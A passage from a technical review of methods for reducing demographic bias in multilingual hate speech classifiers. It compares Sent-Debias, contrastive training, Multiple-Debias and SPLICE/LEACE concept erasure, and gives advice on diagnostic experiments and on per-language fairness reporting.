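A failed training run therefore explains the Italian and Spanish scores at least as well as a harmful projection does. The weakness of this explanation is that Lin and colleagues trained mBERT successfully in their other experiments with what they describe as the same settings, so something specific to the Sent-Debias runs must have changed. It could be the projection itself, the training languages, a frozen encoder or a difference in the code.

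### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The simplest and most useful experiment is to run the Sent-Debias code with the projection switched off and everything else unchanged. If the classifier still fails in Spanish, Sent-Debias is not the cause. If it works, further comparisons can narrow down what the projection does.

| Comparison | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Replace the bias direction with random ones | If the classifier still fails, the content of the direction doesn't matter |
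| Train on English only, on each language separately and on all five together, with and without the projection | If English-only training fails either way, missing training data is the cause |
| Keep the classifier but choose a new cut-off for each language | If accuracy recovers, the projection shifted the scores |
| Keep the projected embeddings but retrain the classifier's weights in each language | If AUC recovers, the information was still there and the old weights were the problem |
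| Apply the projection only at test time, then during training too | If only the first version fails, the classifier needed to adapt |
| Estimate the direction from English and from the target language, before and after fine-tuning | If accuracy changes, the source of the direction matters |

A new cut-off should come from the development set, since choosing it on the test set would make the result look too good. One can also test the shift by subtracting only each tweet's deviation from its language average along the bias direction:

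h′ = h − ⟨h − μ, v⟩v

This removes the same variation between tweets as the ordinary projection but leaves the language's average embedding where it was. If an unchanged classifier works with this version but fails with the ordinary projection, the shift in the average caused the failure.

The random directions are also a useful control for bias scores. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports that INLP lowered one measure of gender association in word vectors to 0.008, while a single targeted projection lowered it to 0.173. Adding random projections to the targeted one produced the same improvement as INLP. A better bias score after Sent-Debias would therefore be stronger evidence that the method removes bias if removing random directions didn't produce the same improvement.

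Spanish is the best language to test first because its undebiased classifier clearly works. Its accuracy of 72% on 739 test tweets has a margin of error of about three percentage points, compared with nearly six for Portuguese, at 60% on 285 tweets. Each comparison also needs several random seeds, since a single failed run could look like an effect of the projection.

Before training these classifiers, one can check what the bias direction represents by calculating ⟨h, v⟩ for every tweet. If this number predicts the language or the hate speech label much better than it predicts the author's gender, the method has found the wrong direction. The check needs only the encoder, the direction and the labels already in the corpus.

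## Which alternatives keep accuracy while reducing bias?

Sent-Debias finds the bias direction without task labels, so it can remove information that a hate speech classifier needs. The main alternatives are to train the classifier and encoder jointly with a fairness loss, retrain the encoder on balanced text, or use the task labels to design the projection. Only the first has results on the five-language hate speech corpus.

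### Contrastive training on the hate speech corpus

The experiment that produced the Sent-Debias results was mainly a test of another method. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on all five languages with three losses at once. One is the ordinary classification loss. The other two are contrastive losses, which fall when chosen pairs of texts get more similar embeddings. The language loss draws together tweets that have the same label but are in different languages. The debiasing loss draws together tweets that have the same label but come from different groups of authors, such as men and women. For tweet i, the debiasing loss is

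Lᵢ = −Σ_{q∈Q} log [ exp(sim(vᵢ, v_q)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(vᵢ, v_k)/τ) ]

Here v is a tweet's CLS vector, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The set Q holds the tweets in the same training batch that share tweet i's label but not its author group, while k runs over the whole batch. The language loss has the same form, with tweets in other languages in place of Q. The total is

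L = αL_language + βL_debiasing + (1 − α − β)L_classification

Suppose τ is 0.5 and a batch contains four tweets. The first, a hateful tweet by a man, has a similarity of 0.8 with another man's hateful tweet, 0.5 with a woman's hateful tweet and 0.2 with a man's harmless tweet. The first tweet's debiasing loss is 1.22, and it falls to 0.83 if training raises the similarity with the woman's tweet to 0.8.

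Because Q contains only tweets with the same label, the loss doesn't push men's hateful tweets towards women's harmless ones. This avoids much of the conflict that He and colleagues found in linear erasure, where hiding an attribute overall can create a gap within each class. The encoder also learns the task during debiasing, so it can move useful information to where the debiasing loss doesn't affect it.

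The method needs no word lists, and Lin and colleagues describe it as extensible to any language. But it needs to know the author's attribute for each training tweet, which few corpora include. It also depends on the mix of tweets in each batch of 32. If batches are drawn at random, about 25 of the 32 tweets are in English, and fewer than half of the batches contain any Portuguese.

### Results for the four attributes

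Lin and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each attribute. The table gives averages over the languages, and the arrows start from the joint classifier without debiasing.

| Classifier | Accuracy, % | Macro-F, % | AUC | MED | MUED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, no debiasing | 76.28 | 68.21 | 0.7583 | – | – |
| Debiased for age | 76.32 | 69.14 | 0.7815 | 0.0645 → 0.0536 | 0.0306 → 0.0159 |
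| Debiased for gender | 75.75 | 69.26 | 0.7764 | 0.0645 → 0.0358 | 0.0126 → 0.0028 |
| Debiased for race | 76.57 | 68.22 | 0.7732 | 0.0278 → 0.0227 | 0.0540 → 0.0443 |
| Debiased for country | 74.78 | 67.97 | 0.7677 | 0.0562 → 0.0451 | 0.0059 → 0.0152 |

The average gap in false positive rates (MED) fell for every attribute, and accuracy hardly changed for three of them. For country, however, accuracy fell by 1.5 points, and the gap in the pooled data (MUED) more than doubled.

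Other methods beat the contrastive method on some measures. Training a separate classifier for each language gave higher average accuracy (76.64%) and macro-F (70.02%). The adversarial method FGM had the highest AUC, 0.8066. PGD, the other adversarial method, made macro-F more equal across languages, except in the comparison with the country classifier. Sent-Debias had a lower MED for age, gender and country, but it had almost stopped flagging tweets in several languages.

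The joint classifier's MED columns for gender and age are identical, and the age column is probably the copy, judging by the published strategy destructiveness (SD) scores. FGM and PGD don't target an attribute, so each is a single classifier scored four times, and working backwards from PGD's SD scores gives the joint classifier's averages. The result for gender is 0.0645, as printed, but the result for age is about 0.062, so the improvement for age is slightly smaller than it looks. The printed rise in the English age gap, from 0.0583 to 0.0964, is probably not real, since every other classifier in the experiment has an English age gap of at least 0.0885.

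The gender figures allow a comparison by language. The first column of numbers is the macro-F of a classifier that never flags a tweet.

| Language | Macro-F, never flags | Macro-F | AUC | MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.0 | 85.13 → 84.71 | 0.9247 → 0.9283 | 0.0583 → 0.0622 |
| Italian | 42.0 | 65.17 → 62.53 | 0.7224 → 0.7104 | 0.0554 → 0.0341 |
| Spanish | 37.9 | 71.58 → 70.14 | 0.8016 → 0.8041 | 0.0284 → 0.0211 |
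| Polish | 46.2 | 64.40 → 67.23 | 0.7431 → 0.8110 | 0.0012 → 0.0409 |
| Portuguese | 37.8 | 54.79 → 61.71 | 0.5996 → 0.6281 | 0.1792 → 0.0208 |

Unlike with Sent-Debias, the classifier remained useful in all five languages. The evidence that it became fairer is weaker. The average MED fell only because of Portuguese, and without Portuguese it rises from 0.036 to 0.040. If men and women wrote equal numbers of the harmless Portuguese tweets, the Portuguese improvement amounts to about seven false alarms moving from one group to the other.

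Lin and colleagues also trained the classifiers without the debiasing loss. Without it, average MED was higher for gender (0.0590), race (0.0518) and country (0.0810), which suggests the loss helps. For age, average MED was 0.0543, almost the same as with the loss.

These runs also show roughly how much the scores vary for reasons unrelated to debiasing. Without the debiasing loss, the attribute labels have no effect on training, so the four runs should differ only in settings such as the loss weights. Their average accuracy ranged from 73.62% to 75.85%, and their Spanish accuracy from 62.92% to 69.96%. The difference between 76.32% and 76.28% is therefore no evidence of a gain. Lin and colleagues also tuned the loss weights and temperatures of their own method, which may have given it an advantage over the baselines. However, the difference from Sent-Debias, whose average macro-F was 50.86%,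 is far too large to be explained by this variation or the tuning.

### Multiple-Debias: retraining on swapped text

Author labels are unnecessary in the method that Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Multiple-Debias*. They applied it to mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa in three stages:

1. They translated English lists of gender, race and religion terms and swapped the terms in Wikipedia text in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.
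2. They trained the encoder on this text. One version adjusts all the weights. The others use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition: extra layers (adapters), or extra vectors placed in the input (prompt tuning) or in every layer (prefix tuning).
3. When the model predicts a word, they add a prompt such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". Words that become more likely with this prompt are probably biased, so the method lowers their probability.

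The first stage swaps individual terms, so it can leave Spanish and German sentences with the agreement errors described earlier. Liang, Zeng and colleagues checked the translated lists by hand only in Chinese and German.

They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, machine-translated into the four languages other than English. The table shows the average distance from the unbiased score of 50, so lower is better.

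| Model and attribute | Before | All weights | Adapter | Prompt | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, gender | 4.71 | 2.66 | 3.85 | 2.24 | 3.06 |
| mBERT, race | 7.02 | 5.32 | 7.44 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| mBERT, religion | 16.08 | 14.18 | 15.24 | 15.86 | 17.54 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, gender | 6.96 | 2.49 | 2.02 | 5.70 | 4.58 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, race | 7.84 | 12.43 | 7.42 | 5.93 | 10.14 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, religion | 15.64 | 5.19 | 7.68 | 9.74 | 5.98 |

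Only prompt tuning improved all six averages, one of them by just 0.22 points. Adjusting all the weights gave the largest single improvement, for religion in XLM-RoBERTa, but made the same model's race score much worse. For religion in mBERT, the original self-debiasing method alone reached 7.05, much better than every version of the combined method.

Many of the reported scores are multiples of 0.83, which is what 120 sentence pairs would produce. With so few pairs, a model with no preference would score an average of 3.6 points away from 50 by chance. mBERT's gender score of 4.71 therefore left little measurable bias to remove. The improvement for religion in XLM-RoBERTa is much harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from a single seed.

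There is also reason to doubt that a translated CrowS-Pairs measures the same biases as the original. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) scored ten language models on English stereotype items, reworded versions of them and translations into seven languages. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording but only 0.23 with its score after translation. Even among translations judged faithful, the correlation was 0.27. However, the study used larger models and different test items.

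Liang, Zeng and colleagues did not test any classification task, and part of their improvement may not carry over to one. Their third stage changes the probabilities of predicted words but not the sentence embeddings, so a hate speech classifier built on those embeddings would benefit only from the first two stages. It would therefore gain nothing from the prompts, which helped most for gender in mBERT. The prompts without the swapped text reached an average score of 2.64, while the swapped text without the prompts scored 4.85, slightly worse than the original model.

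Retraining can also reduce accuracy. In English, Kaneko and Bollegala trained encoders so that the vectors of words such as "nurse" became perpendicular to those of gendered words. They also penalised changes to the original vectors. When they applied this training to every token in every layer, BERT's average score on five tasks fell only from 75.8 to 74.9, but RoBERTa's fell from 80.6 to 68.7. A control labelled "random" lowered RoBERTa's average further, to 66.5, so the training procedure may have done more damage than the removal of gender information.

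### Erasure that preserves the task

A projection can also take the task into account. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, extend LEACE with a method called SPLICE. Write Σ_xz for the covariance between the embeddings and the sensitive attribute, and Σ_xy for their covariance with the task label. SPLICE chooses a projection P that satisfies

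PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

SPLICE picks the projection that changes the embeddings least while meeting two conditions. The projection must stop any linear classifier from predicting the protected attribute, as LEACE and SAL also do, and it must leave the linear relation between the embeddings and the task label unchanged. No such projection exists if the attribute and the task label lie along the same direction.

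Suppose two-dimensional embeddings vary equally in every direction, men's and women's tweets differ by (1, 0), and hateful and harmless tweets differ by (1, 1). SAL and LEACE turn an embedding (a, b) into (0, b), while SPLICE turns it into (b, b). Both remove the difference between men and women, but SAL and LEACE shrink the difference between hateful and harmless tweets to (0, 1), while SPLICE keeps it at (1, 1). After SPLICE, a classifier that already has weights of (1, 1) therefore still scores hateful tweets two points higher on average and can keep its cut-off.

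SPLICE doesn't recover any information in this example, though, because (0, b) and (b, b) both depend only on b, so a new classifier can make the same predictions from either. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that all projections that erase the same directions lead to identical predictions after retraining without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). SPLICE can therefore do better only if the classifier keeps its old weights or the retraining uses regularisation.

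On the full set of English biographies, its advantage was small even then. The TPR gap is in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, old classifier | TPR gap, old classifier | Accuracy, retrained | TPR gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31 | 14.20 | 81.55 | 14.24 |
| SAL | 78.35 | 13.26 | 81.47 | 12.90 |
| LEACE | 81.07 | 12.12 | 81.62 | 13.13 |
| SPLICE | 81.11 | 12.36 | 81.64 | 13.27 |

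SPLICE and LEACE kept almost all of the accuracy, but neither reduced the TPR gap by much more than two points.

Holstege and colleagues found that SPLICE's accuracy advantage over LEACE and SAL grew as gender and profession became more closely linked, both overall and for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. When they selected biographies so that 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not, LEACE kept 7% of the squared size of the covariance between embeddings and profession and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLICE keeps all of it by design.

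Another experiment tested SPLICE on toxic comments in English, German and French, using a multilingual encoder called E5. It erased the language of the comment rather than anything about its author. The training data made toxicity increasingly common in English, so that a classifier could learn to treat English itself as a sign of toxicity. SPLICE again did better than LEACE and SAL when the association was strong. The experiment shows that the method can work on a multilingual encoder, but it provides no evidence about gender or age bias.

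Holstege and colleagues used SPLICE on three Llama models in English to remove the stereotype that links "plumber" with "he" while keeping the factual link between "waitress" and "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before SPLICE and by 0.79 after it, where 1 means no effect. The effect of factual gender rose from 15.71 to 24.27 with SPLICE, but fell to 12.14 with LEACE and to 5.90 with SAL. A similar approach might work in languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, for example, it might remove the stereotype but keep the difference between *enfermero* and *enfermera*, if someone collected comparable scores for Spanish words.

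### Newer models and methods

Other recent work reduces the accuracy lost to erasure in English. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports a method that hid gender almost completely in BERT embeddings of the biographies and kept about 74% accuracy in predicting professions, without using profession labels. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) separates the task from the unwanted attribute before erasing anything. This step raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy with every erasure method tested, on four datasets.

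Researchers have largely stopped using mBERT for hate speech detection. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) fine-tunes the language model Llama 3 8B on one language at a time and tests each version on 14 languages. It also trains on a mixture with 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts per language, to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the amount of data. The study measures transfer, not fairness between groups of authors, but the balanced mixture would also suit a debiasing experiment because English could no longer dominate the training batches.

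*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identifies individual neurons that contribute to biased answers in English, Chinese, German and Filipino, and lowers their activations. These neurons are concentrated in the top layers, but the concentration varies with the language and the type of bias. Neurons identified in English may therefore be a poor guide to bias in another language, much like an English bias direction.

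### What each method requires

| Method | Attribute labels | Task labels | Word lists | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent-Debias | No | No | Yes | New classifier |
| SAL, LEACE | Yes | No | No | New classifier |
| SPLICE | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing, or a new classifier |
| Contrastive method | Yes | Yes | No | Encoder and classifier |
| Multiple-Debias | No | No | Yes, plus prompts | Encoder or a small addition, then a classifier |

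Sent-Debias and Multiple-Debias can use unlabelled text in the target language. The other methods normally need labelled texts in that language, although IMSAE is designed to avoid this by combining several source languages. SPLICE needs both attribute labels and hate speech labels, but they can come from different collections, provided that the two contain similar writing, because SPLICE can estimate the two covariances separately.

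For author bias, attribute labels are probably the hardest requirement to meet and also the hardest to replace, because word lists describe the people mentioned in a text rather than its author. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses textual profiles instead of labels to find the directions to erase. Its main experiments remove 50 directions from frozen models, and it recommends that each user set this number according to how they want to balance fairness and accuracy.

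When labels are available and the encoder is frozen, LEACE is a sensible first choice because it is fast and preserved accuracy well in English. Contrastive training takes more computation, but it is the only one of these methods with evidence that the resulting hate speech classifiers work in all five languages.

### What to report for each language

*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), a survey, calls for routine fairness audits that disclose error rates by demographic group and performance gaps between language communities. For a debiased classifier, a useful report would give the following for every language:

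- macro-F and AUC, averaged over several training runs
- the same scores for the same code without debiasing, and for a classifier that always gives the most common label
- the true and false positive rates of each group, with the number of tweets behind them
- a confidence interval for each gap between groups

Accuracy alone can make a classifier look better or worse than it is. In Italian, the contrastive classifier for age had an accuracy of 70.93%, below the 72.5% of a baseline that never flags anything. But its macro-F was 63.2%, against 42.0% for the baseline, so it had learned something useful.

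The confidence intervals are likely to be wide. In Spanish, the joint classifier found 80% of the 288 hateful test tweets. If two groups wrote 144 of them each, the 95% interval for the TPR gap would be about ±9 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take roughly 490 hateful tweets per group, more than the entire Portuguese corpus contains.

Another problem with MED is that it can't be negative, so chance differences always count as bias. The joint classifier wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless Spanish tweets. With two equal groups, a perfectly fair classifier with that rate would still have an average MED of about 0.035. The Spanish gender gaps were smaller than this both before contrastive training (0.0284) and after it (0.0211), so they aren't evidence of bias or of improvement.

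A permutation test can check whether a gap is larger than expected by chance. It involves shuffling the group labels many times, recalculating the gap each time and counting how often it is at least as large as the real one. Kumar uses a related test for stereotype scores and also inserts differences of a known size to see how often the test detects them, a check that other studies could adopt. With about 360 items per language, the test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%.

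When several tweets come from the same author, the shuffling should keep them together, and confidence intervals should come from resampling authors rather than tweets. This matters most in the Polish data, which has 86 authors, because treating tweets as independent would make a gap look far more certain than it is.
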